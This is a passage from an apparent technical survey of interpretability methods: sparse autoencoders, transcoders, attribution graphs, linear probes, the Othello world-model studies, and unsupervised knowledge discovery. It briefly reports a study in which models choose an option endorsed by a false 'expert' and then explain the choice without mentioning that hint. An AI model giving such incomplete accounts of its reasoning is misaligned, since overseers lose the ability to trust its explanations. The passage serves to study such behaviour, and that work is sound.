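A more direct test is to put $\hat h$ in place of $h$ and let the rest of the network run. Researchers then look at the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the token that actually comes next. They often report the share of the loss that the reconstruction recovers:

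$$\frac{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{deleted}}$ is the loss when the whole activation is deleted. With losses of 12, 2.5 and 2 for the deleted, spliced and original versions, the share is 95%, mainly because deleting the activation raises the loss so much. But splicing still raises the loss by 0.5, which means that the probability of the correct token has typically fallen to about 61% of what it was.

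Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, also points out that the share recovered is still 100% if the correct token keeps its probability and all the other probabilities change. Gurnee therefore prefers the KL divergence, which compares the whole next-token distribution before and after the replacement.

These measures do let researchers compare tools. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) plots the interpretability of latents against the increase in loss. A transcoder with an added linear path from input to output had a better trade-off between the two than SAEs did.

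The most demanding version of the test uses a replacement model, in which transcoders stand in for some or all of the network's MLPs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer language model at Anthropic. Their best replacement gave the same most likely next token as the original in 50% of cases. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but the two figures aren't comparable. The 98.7% is for that study's own prompts, whereas Ameisen and colleagues used varied text and left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence.

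Results for image models also depend on what researchers replace. For a vision transformer, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that performance stayed close to the original when transcoders replaced only late layers but declined when they replaced every layer at every position. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. The resulting images had the same composition and style as the originals but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

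Splicing in reconstructions can also spoil an experiment about something else. Suppose a researcher wants to know what the language latent does in the two-number example. The activation is $(10, 1)$, and a tool that recovers only the language returns $(10, 0)$. If the researcher switches the latent to French and splices in the result, the network receives $(-10, 0)$. The verb forms go wrong, and it looks as if the language latent controls them. The remedy, set out by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, is to keep the error and change only what the latents contribute:

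$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

where $D$ holds the latents' directions and $z'$ the edited values. The network then receives $(-10, 1)$, and the verbs are unaffected.

### Splitting the error in two

Most researchers had treated the error as something to reduce. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what it consists of. They took existing SAEs for two sizes of Gemma 2 and for Llama 3.1 8B, and collected about 247,000 activations from 300 passages of text. On 150,000 of these they fitted a matrix $B$ to predict the error from the activation, and they tested it on the rest:

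$$e = \underbrace{B h}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(e - B h)}_{\text{non-linear error}}$$

The matrix accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The size of the error was even easier to predict. In most layers, a linear function of the activation accounted for 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length.

SAE reconstructions tend to be too short, by about 10% here, but this does not seem to fully explain such results. If $B$ were simply predicting the missing length, the linear error would point in almost the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. Engels and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.5.

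A tool that misses a direction completely produces linear error. In the two-number example, the tool that recovers only the language leaves the error $(0, h_2)$, which is an exact linear function of $h$. Non-linear error can arise when the encoder misjudges the strength of its latents in a way that varies with the input. Engels and colleagues suspect the linear part consists mostly of features the SAE hasn't learned, plus a dense component that no short list of directions can capture. They suspect the non-linear part consists mostly of mistakes the SAE introduces.

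As dictionaries grew at a fixed sparsity, the linear error in the middle layers shrank while the non-linear error stayed roughly constant. In some other layers, the non-linear error fell slightly. If the middle-layer trend continues, larger SAEs will still have about the same non-linear error, however many latents they add.

Engels and colleagues then trained a new SAE on each part. They started from the error of an SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where the two parts were about equal in size. The SAE trained on the linear error left 54% of its variance unexplained, and the one trained on the non-linear error left 59%. To test interpretability, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each latent and used it to predict when the latent would be active. Latents from the linear error scored about five percentage points higher. Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction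 recovered the network's lost performance roughly in proportion to that part's size.

These differences are small, and each SAE explained less than half of its target. They suggest that the linear error contains somewhat more of what SAEs can learn, but not that the two parts are different in kind. When Engels and colleagues used a slower, more accurate method to choose latent values, total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the non-linear part hardly changed. If the SAE causes that part, the problem is probably in its directions rather than in how the encoder chooses latent values.

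They also tested the split on artificial data with known amounts of noise, and their estimates correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90. But they built these data from an SAE's reconstructions, which are sparse sums of directions by construction. When they used sums of random directions instead, the method failed. So the split can be trusted to the extent that real activations resemble an SAE's reconstructions, and how closely they do is part of what researchers want to find out.

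### Errors compared with random changes

If the network ignored the error, replacing $h$ with $\hat h$ should do little harm. Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 Small with two million tokens of text, comparing each SAE reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the network's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. For attention outputs, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7. The gap remained when Gurnee replaced the activation at a single position, so it did not come from errors adding up along the text.

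Gurnee concluded that SAEs make systematic errors, and that reducing reconstruction error further might not make them more faithful. A commenter on the post saw the same result as tentative evidence in favour of SAEs, because an SAE with the right directions but slightly wrong values would do more damage than a random change. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 dimensions, so a random change of length 1 typically shifts the component along any given direction by only about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.04$, which may well be too small to affect later layers. A change of the same length along a direction that later layers read shifts that component by 1. Gurnee replied that this explanation predicted uniformly bad SAE errors, whereas many of them were no worse than random ones.

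Later work supports the view that random changes were an unfair comparison. Engels and colleagues report that the gap disappeared when Heimersheim and Mendel, and then Lee and Heimersheim, instead used the difference between two randomly chosen activations as the baseline direction. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random direction mostly misses the ones that matter. SAE errors are therefore about as harmful as a step of the same length towards another real activation, which means they are not unusually harmful.

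### Noise, missing features or another format

There are at least three things the leftover could be, once researchers have allowed for the SAE's own mistakes. It could be noise, meaning variation that later layers ignore. It could consist of features of the usual kind, each with its own direction and rarely active, that the dictionary lacks. Or the network could be using it in some other format, such as a curve, a variable that is always active, or an intermediate result spread over several layers. Each possibility leads to different predictions:

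| Leftover | If researchers remove it | If they add latents | What describes it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | the output hardly changes | any fall in the error leaves the output no better | nothing related to a task |
| Features not yet found | the output changes in specific ways, one for each feature | the error keeps falling, and the new latents recur with other seeds | a longer list of sparse directions |
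| Another format | the output changes | the error levels off, or falls as latents cut one structure into ever smaller pieces | a compact model of a different form |

Both parts of the error affect the loss, which does not fit the explanation that the error is noise. The other two explanations are harder to tell apart, because both are compatible with an error that falls as latents are added. More latents lower the error even on a curve such as the circle of weekdays.

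The usual terms for reconstruction error imply that it consists of undiscovered features. Engels and colleagues label the part of the error that shrinks with dictionary size "absent features". Ameisen and colleagues call their leftover error "dark matter" and attribute it partly to dictionaries too small to have a latent for every concept the model might know. That may be right, but if researchers count all leftover error as undiscovered features, they will respond to every failure with a larger dictionary, and no amount of error can be evidence that the network computes in some other way. The part that the tool recovers would still count as support for the claim that activations consist of sparse directions.

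Engels and colleagues avoid this with their extrapolated floor, which makes the hypothesis of missing features falsifiable. They conclude that SAEs may never learn some of the non-linear error. Other researchers could test the hypothesis by naming a missing feature in advance, showing from the network's behaviour that the network uses it, and then looking for it in the error with labelled examples. If a larger dictionary later had a matching latent, the term "undiscovered" would be justified, at least for that feature.

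*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, an online research report, comes close to such a test. It examines how Gemma 2 2B chooses the verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". The researchers used a circuit of SAE latents and error terms. Removing the errors of the residual-stream SAEs destroyed the circuit's performance, and restoring a small group of latents in the middle-to-late layers repaired it completely. The errors had evidently been helping to produce those latents.

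The researchers suggest that the errors hold intermediate results spread over several layers, which would be another format. But an ordinary feature missing from one layer's dictionary could have the same effect if a later latent depended on it. The researchers planned to distinguish these possibilities with an SAE-like tool that covers several layers, but got stuck on training it.

Their report also shows how an average can hide failures. They measured a circuit's performance as a share of the full network's, with

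$$F = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{network}) - m(\text{nothing})} ,$$

where $m$ is the network's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one, and "nothing" means that every part has its average value. On some prompts the network had almost no preference, so the denominator was close to zero and $F$ took extreme values. A circuit of about a thousand nodes scored 0.83 on average over all prompts. On prompts where the network was confident it scored only 0.53, because it worked well about half of the time and failed almost completely otherwise.

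### How an attribution graph is built

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to trace computations through the MLPs, and Ameisen and colleagues developed this into a method for explaining a network's answer to a single prompt. They call their latents "features" on purpose, because they think the word better captures the role of these units in the computation. Their method has these steps:

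1. They train a cross-layer transcoder. Its imitation of layer $\ell$'s MLP output is $\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$, where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the values of the latents that read the residual stream at layer $\ell'$.
2. They run the original network on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its rescaling factors and the difference $y^\ell - \hat y^\ell$ at every layer and position.
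3. They build a local replacement model for this prompt only. It keeps the recorded attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed, and adds each recorded difference back as a constant.
4. They draw a graph whose nodes are the active latents, the prompt's tokens, the constants from step 3 (the error nodes) and the possible next tokens. The edge from node $s$ to node $t$ has the weight $a_s w_{s \to t}$, the amount that $s$ contributes to the input of $t$.
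5. They prune the graph to about a tenth of its nodes, which typically loses 20% of the influence on the output.
6. They label the remaining latents and group similar ones by hand.

With everything else held fixed, the contributions to a latent add up to its input. If that input is 5, the graph might show that 3 came from an earlier latent, 1 from a token and 1 from an error node.

The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original network, but this is not evidence for the transcoder, since step 3 guarantees it. A transcoder whose latents were never active would produce the same match, because the error nodes would supply the MLPs' entire output. It is more informative to measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes.

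Suppose that the output gets 80% of its input from latent A and 20% from an error node, and that A gets half of its input from the prompt's tokens and half from another error node. Then only $0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$ of the influence on the output starts at the tokens. Ameisen and colleagues call this share the replacement score. Their completeness score is more lenient, and gives credit for each node's explained inputs even if the trail later ends in an error. For a prompt that the 18-layer model completed with "telephone", the two scores were:

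| Transcoder | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| One cross-layer transcoder | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Separate transcoders for each layer | 0.37 | 0.78 |

So even in the better graph, almost 40% of the influence on the answer started at error nodes. These nodes have no incoming edges, and nobody can interpret them. The largest cross-layer transcoder for this model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, compared with 21.7% for the largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model.

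### What the graphs leave out

Error nodes sometimes hide the entire mechanism behind a response. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal.

Because the method fixes the attention patterns, its graphs also don't explain why the network attends to one word rather than another. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off at "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The network presumably attends to the earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" came just before it, but the graph shows only that information flowed from that "Sally" to the prediction. Earlier methods could explain this behaviour in small models, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method is a step backwards in this respect.

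Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) states that attribution graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps a model took. Knowledge Atlas, a collection of online notes, reports that the method yields satisfying insight on about 25% of prompts. The published case studies therefore represent the prompts on which the method worked, and provide little evidence of how the network handles the rest.

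### The right output by a different route

A replacement model could have no reconstruction error and still compute its outputs differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a transcoder that was perfect on its training text might have learned a different function, and that the difference would show up on unusual inputs.

Cross-layer transcoders have a particular incentive to take shortcuts. Suppose that the word "Copenhagen" makes layer 1 of a network write a direction $u$ for Denmark, and that layer 2 reads $u$ and writes a direction $v$ for the Danish language. A faithful transcoder needs one latent for each step. A cross-layer transcoder can instead use a single latent that reads "Copenhagen" in layer 1 and writes $u$ there and $v$ in layer 2. If the directions have length one and the penalty is proportional to the length of everything a latent writes, the comparison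 is:

| | Two latents | One latent |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sparsity penalty | $2\lambda$ | $1.41\lambda$ |
| Effect of removing $u$ between the layers | $v$ disappears | $v$ remains |

Training favours the single latent, but in the network $v$ depends on $u$. Someone reading the graph would wrongly conclude that the original network computes the language directly from the city, as the replacement does.

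*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this happening in a toy network that computes logical functions in known steps. The transcoders matched the network's behaviour but represented its multi-step circuits as sums of one-step circuits, and common sparsity penalties could encourage this. The evidence from real language models is preliminary. An online version of the work, which came out of a one-week project, reports that cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes implied sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. In those cases, at least one account must be wrong or seriously incomplete, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

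Ameisen and colleagues give an example of such a disagreement. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", their per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven nodes, all about Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder merged the chain into latents in layer 1. They consider this mostly an advantage, since the repeated steps seemed to do the same thing and the graph became much easier to read. But the per-layer graph also showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph could not show. They write that if this reinforcement also happens in the original network, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful here.

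A transcoder for a single layer can go wrong as well. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread discusses a network that computes absolute values, which takes two units for each number:

$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

If the input is $(3, 4)$, a faithful transcoder has two active latents with values 3 and 4, and the penalty is $7\lambda$. A single latent with direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and value 5 gives the same output with a penalty of $5\lambda$. If this input is common enough in the training data, a transcoder with a spare latent can lower its loss by memorizing an output that the network computes each time.

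Testing on unusual inputs would expose that latent, but not every difference. Georg Lange pointed out in a discussion of the work on unfaithful circuits that one program can multiply by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school, and both will be right on every input. Similar outputs are therefore weak evidence of similar steps. Yet *DifFRACT* infers from similar images that its transcoders are faithful enough for circuit analysis. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* found no circuit of a certain kind in its smallest model, and takes the 98.7% agreement to rule out poor transcoders as the reason. But a transcoder could reach the same answers through different steps and so hide the circuit.

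### Checks by intervention

Researchers have to interfere with the original network to find out which route it takes. Ameisen and colleagues changed latents' contributions inside it and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. When Haiku calculates 36 + 59, the graph shows one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the latents for numbers ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the network had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit and left the tens digit unchanged. This is impressive because the last digit changed while the approximate size of the sum stayed the same. But suppressing the latents for 9 gave 91, when by the same reasoning the answer should have been 92, from 6 + 6. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading too much into such numbers.

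Some of these checks could hardly have failed. An edge in the graph is the product of a latent's value and a fixed weight. When researchers change the value and measure the effect on the next latent, with attention still frozen, they are largely multiplying by the same weight again. Ameisen and colleagues state that direct effects are "nearly forced to be confirmed", and that in some set-ups confirmation is guaranteed. Indirect effects are the real test. If latent A excites B, and B excites C, suppressing A will reduce B almost automatically, but the effect on C depends on the network.

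They also often set latents to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero did too little, and usually chose the range of layers that produced the largest effect. Both choices make it easier to confirm that a latent has some effect in the expected direction, but harder to learn whether the graph's estimate of the effect's size is accurate.

Their broader measurements, over 20 prompts, are more informative. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent from the original network, though direct effects may account for some of this agreement. They also made the same changes in the original network and in the local replacement model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies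 grew from layer to layer, and larger dictionaries did slightly worse. A graph may therefore describe one or two steps fairly well but a long chain of steps poorly.

Even a successful intervention can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, $p$ and $q$, where $p$ indicates some concept but has no effect on the output, and $q$ controls the output but is normally 0. A researcher has one activation $(p, q) = (1, 0)$ with the concept and one $(-1, 0)$ without it, and copies the component along $(1, 1)/\sqrt 2$ from the first to the second. The result is $(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$. The output changes because $q$ is now 1. The researcher concludes that this direction carries the concept to the output, but the unmodified network has no such connection.

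The outcome of an intervention also depends on which transcoder supplies the latents. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) used open models to re-examine Anthropic's finding that a language model plans its rhymes in advance. It measured how much likelier a different rhyme word became when the model was steered towards it. With one family of cross-layer transcoders, the word became $10^5$ to $10^7$ times likelier and reached probabilities between 0.48 and 0.85. With another, it became 4 to 157 times likelier, and its probability never exceeded five in a million. The study attributes the difference to the transcoders rather than the models. A researcher with only one family would have called the effect either dramatic or marginal, and would probably have taken this for a fact about how the model writes poetry.

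Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, attribute part of the problem to transcoders using functions of a different form from the network's own, which makes their results hard to relate to the network's parameters. They instead decompose the parameters themselves into pieces that add up to the originals. During training, the method identifies the pieces the network needs for each input, and an adversarial search then removes whichever combination of the other pieces changes the output most. If the output stays nearly the same, the removed pieces were unnecessary for that input. They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and used the result to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. The training objective still rewards using as few pieces as possible on each input, so the form of the decomposition again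 depends partly on an assumption about sparsity.

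## Probes that define the concept they detect

With a probe, unlike an SAE or a transcoder, the researcher supplies the concept in advance as a set of labelled examples. The classifier learns whatever separates those examples, which may not be the concept the researcher intended, so substitution can still occur even though the examples come from outside the tool.

### How a probe narrows a concept

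Suppose that a researcher wants to know whether a language model distinguishes true statements from false ones. A linear probe takes four steps:

1. The researcher writes statements such as "Eighty is larger than thirty" and labels each one true or false.
2. The model processes each statement, and the researcher records an activation $h$, usually at the last token.
3. A fitting procedure finds a direction $w$ for which $w \cdot h$ is high on the true statements and low on the false ones.
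4. The researcher scores the probe on statements that played no part in the fitting.

The concept narrows in step 3. The procedure uses only activations and labels, so "true" comes to mean whatever the statements labelled true have in common. Step 4 won't reveal this narrowing if the new statements follow the same pattern as the old ones.

In a toy example, an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second is 3 if the statement begins with a large number and −3 if it begins with a small one. Statements of the form "x is larger than y" are mostly true when x is large, and suppose that in the training set this always holds. A simple way to fit the probe is to subtract the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones, which gives $w = (2, 6)$:

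| Statement | Activation | $w \cdot h$ | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eighty is larger than thirty | (1, 3) | 20 | true |
| Twenty is larger than sixty | (−1, −3) | −20 | false |
| Twenty is smaller than sixty | (1, −3) | −16 | false |
| Eighty is smaller than thirty | (−1, 3) | 16 | true |

The probe correctly classifies every "larger than" statement and misclassifies every "smaller than" statement. This model represents truth, but the probe mostly detects the size of the first number.

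Pranjal Garg's *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had trained to separate true from false statements in Meta's Llama-2 models. Garg trained a classifier on the text alone, using short strings of letters and words. It scored 99% on "larger than" statements, but 0% when it was trained on those and tested on "smaller than" statements. When the published probes were trained and tested the same way, they scored 7% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% for the 70-billion-parameter model, where guessing would give 50%. The 7% score means that the 13-billion-parameter model's probe had learned something that reverses when "larger" changes to "smaller".

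Garg recommends comparing every probe with a floor, which is the score that a classifier can reach from some simpler description of the input. The share of the remaining room that the probe recovers is

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}} ,$$

where the ceiling is the best possible score given the full input. For published language-model probes the ceiling is usually unknown, so Garg sets it to 1 and treats $U$ as approximate. The results vary a lot:

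| What the probe predicts | Floor from text alone | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places around the world | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| A user's level of education | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 |

The first two scores are shares of variance explained, and the others are accuracies. The probes do well on world coordinates and the truth of translations, since predictions from the text alone score much lower. The New York score could come from borough names and street numbers. The education probe was trained on conversations in which language models played users with a given level of education, and the wording revealed that level. Garg points out that such a score also cannot rule out that the model represents its user's education.

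### Control tasks

Researchers had worried about a related problem for years: a probe with enough capacity might learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that predicted each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label, which it kept wherever it appeared. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing which word had which label. They defined

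$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task} .$$

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second can memorize nearly anything. Measuring selectivity could also change a conclusion about the network. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity was easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe there even without grammatical information.

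*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that control tasks are unlike language tasks. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has only one label, so the best strategy is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74% on the control task, even though other evidence suggested it was the most selective of those compared. The paper questions whether success on random labels comes from the probe alone.

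Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on activations from different points in a model's written reasoning. A probe could have scored well just by detecting how far along the reasoning was, so the study also trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls.

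However, control tasks would not have helped with the number statements. The toy probe has learned a simple rule that holds throughout its training set, and it might well be unable to memorize random labels. It would then have high selectivity but still detect something other than the intended concept.

### Information that a network holds and information it uses

Even a probe for the right concept may detect information that the network never uses. Hu and colleagues point to a parallel in neuroscience, where researchers can decode the category of an object someone sees from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorize it. They also cite evidence that language models encode grammatical properties that their training task does not require.

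Researchers usually test whether a model uses the information a probe detects by intervening along the probe's direction, but this test also needs a control. Eftekharizadeh (2026) found this in *What Would Falsify It?*, a study of how models explain their answers. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had endorsed a wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models' explanations almost never mentioned the expert. The study then tested whether the computation behind the explanation still used the expert's choice. In one model, a fitted direction recovered that choice with an explained variance of 0.95, and intervening along it changed the model's predictions more than intervening along a random direction did. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76%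 of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the expert had chosen. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that use of the information is "not established", since it could still affect the explanation by some other path.

### The board inside an Othello network

The best-studied case is a small transformer trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips any opposing discs it encloses in a line. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of moves such as "A4", without the rules or the board, and learned to predict legal next moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

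"Emergent World Representations" tested whether a network trained to predict Othello moves kept track of the board. An ordinary program replayed the moves and labelled every square black, white or empty, and probes were trained to predict these labels from the network's activations. Linear probes never got below 20% error. Non-linear probes got down to 1.7%, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. The paper concluded that the network's representation of the board is "nonlinear in an essential way".

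They also tested whether the network uses this information. They adjusted its activations until the non-linear probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked even for boards that could never arise in a real game.

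In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda suspected that the non-linear probe was itself doing some of the computation, and found a clue to this computation in one neuron. On odd moves, when Black plays, the neuron was active if square D1 was white and E2 was black. On even moves, it was active if D1 was black and E2 was white. Both patterns fit the description "D1 is theirs and E2 is mine", where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move. Representing the board this way makes sense for a network that predicts both players' moves, since the rules are the same for both.

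In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then trained linear probes with the labels mine, yours and empty. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for linear probes with the original colour labels.

A small calculation shows why the labels matter so much. For an occupied square, let $m$ be 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let $p$ be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when $m \times p = 1$. A linear probe can only compute $am + bp$ and compare it with a threshold:

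| $m$ | $p$ | Disc | $am + bp$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | black | $a + b$ |
| −1 | −1 | black | $-a - b$ |
| −1 | 1 | white | $-a + b$ |
| 1 | −1 | white | $a - b$ |

The two values for black discs add up to zero, and so do the two for white discs. No threshold can have both black values above it and both white values below it, because the black values would then have the larger sum. A non-linear probe can combine $m$ with $p$ to get the colour, and Nanda thinks the original probe did this.

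### Discovery or redefinition?

Nanda expected networks to represent features linearly. A linear probe failed, but new labels made it succeed. A sceptic could say that Nanda chose the labels to fit the expectation, and that the expectation can never be wrong if researchers may always change the labels. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem with the example of a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance non-linearly but squared distance linearly, and Newton's law uses squared distance.

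Several facts count against the sceptic. The new labels came from studying a neuron, before Nanda had a working probe. Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had predicted that the non-linear probe was computing something from an underlying linear code. Wattenberg, who worked on both studies, had expected the code itself to be non-linear.

The most convincing evidence comes from the original colour labels. On Black's turns, "black" and "mine" mean the same thing. Nanda trained a linear probe for colour only on those turns. It was almost perfect, and it worked fairly well on White's turns if its black and white answers were swapped. The linear code therefore also existed under the old description, but it changed sign with every move, so a single linear probe trained on all moves could not detect it. The new description also keeps the original phenomenon, because anyone who knows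 whose turn it is can translate between the two.

The new probes also outperform a classifier that Garg trained on who had placed each disc, without working out the flips. For black and white, the classifier reached 80% accuracy and the linear colour probe only 74%, so that probe's accuracy was no evidence of anything beyond where the players had put their discs. For mine and yours, the same information gave 81%, while the linear probe reached 99%.

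The interventions add evidence that the network uses the code. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction for a square to the activations, which reduced the average errors from 2.72 to 0.10. The older method, which used the non-linear probe, reduced them to 0.12. Both methods worked, so success at changing the board doesn't show which description is better. On any given move, turning a black disc white is the same change as turning "mine" into "yours" or "yours" into "mine", depending on whose turn it is. The descriptions differ in whether adding one fixed direction should make a disc black on Black's turns and white on White's. Nanda and colleagues added the same directions whichever player was to move, so their low average error supports the relative code, assuming their test positions included both players' turns.

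This was therefore a discovery about the network. The earlier study mistakenly treated a failure with one set of labels as a fact about how the network encodes the board, but its claim that the network represents and uses the board held up. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that other researchers have replicated the finding with different architectures and training set-ups.

The board representation still doesn't fully explain how the network chooses moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues could often read the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than they could read the complete board, which suggests that the network also has shortcuts. Changing the represented board late in the game still changed the network's predictions, so it probably uses both. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the linear board code affected the next move only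 at certain layers, and according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), shallow networks failed to use it. A researcher with only a probe could have concluded that the shallow networks had a model of the board too.

*MetaOthello* describes a growing agreement in interpretability that a "world model" is an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. Taken literally, this definition is too easy to satisfy. In Othello, the list of moves determines the board, so any network that still has the moves in its activations has enough to reconstruct the board, even if it has had no training. The definition needs to limit how much computation the probe may do, or require that the network itself use the reconstructed state.

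### Searching for knowledge without labels

Defenders of probes can cite the Othello case. The labels came from the rules of the game, independently of the network and the probe, so the probes could fail, and the linear colour probes did. An SAE has no such standard unless researchers add one afterwards. The defence is harder to apply to what a language model knows, because researchers can label statements by what people believe to be true but have no list of what the model believes.

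Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way around this, contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labels. It turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, $x^+$ answered "yes" and $x^-$ answered "no", and removes the average difference between the two kinds of text. It then trains a probe $p$, which outputs a probability, to minimize

$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2 .$$

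The left-hand term is small if the probabilities of the two answers add up to one, as a coherent believer's would. The right-hand term penalizes a probe that gives both answers a probability near one half. Burns and colleagues argued that few things in a language model other than knowledge would satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy them perfectly. Suppose that the questions ask whether film reviews are positive, and that a researcher adds the word "Banana" to half of them at random and "Shed" to the rest. For a negative review with "Banana", three possible probes compare as follows:

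| The probe tracks | $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| the review | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Banana" or "Shed" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| nothing, and stays undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The proof shows that such probes are possible, but in practice training might still tend to find probes that detect knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran this experiment on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. On ordinary prompts, the method classified the reviews well. Adding the random words reduced its accuracy on the reviews to 50%, and many of its probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Two standard methods for finding structure in unlabelled data also picked up the random words.

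In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned whether Alice thought the review was positive, and the probes predicted her opinion. But the prompt also stated that everyone copies Alice's answers, so the model may have been predicting that the next answer would match hers, and the probes may have detected that prediction. Whether they detected Alice's opinion or the predicted answer, the probes had not found the model's knowledge about the review.

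The method replaced knowledge with a formal condition, much as operationalism replaces a concept with a procedure, and far too many things other than knowledge satisfy that condition. Farquhar and colleagues could detect this because they had labels for the reviews, which counts in favour of supervised probes.

### Truth, belief and deception

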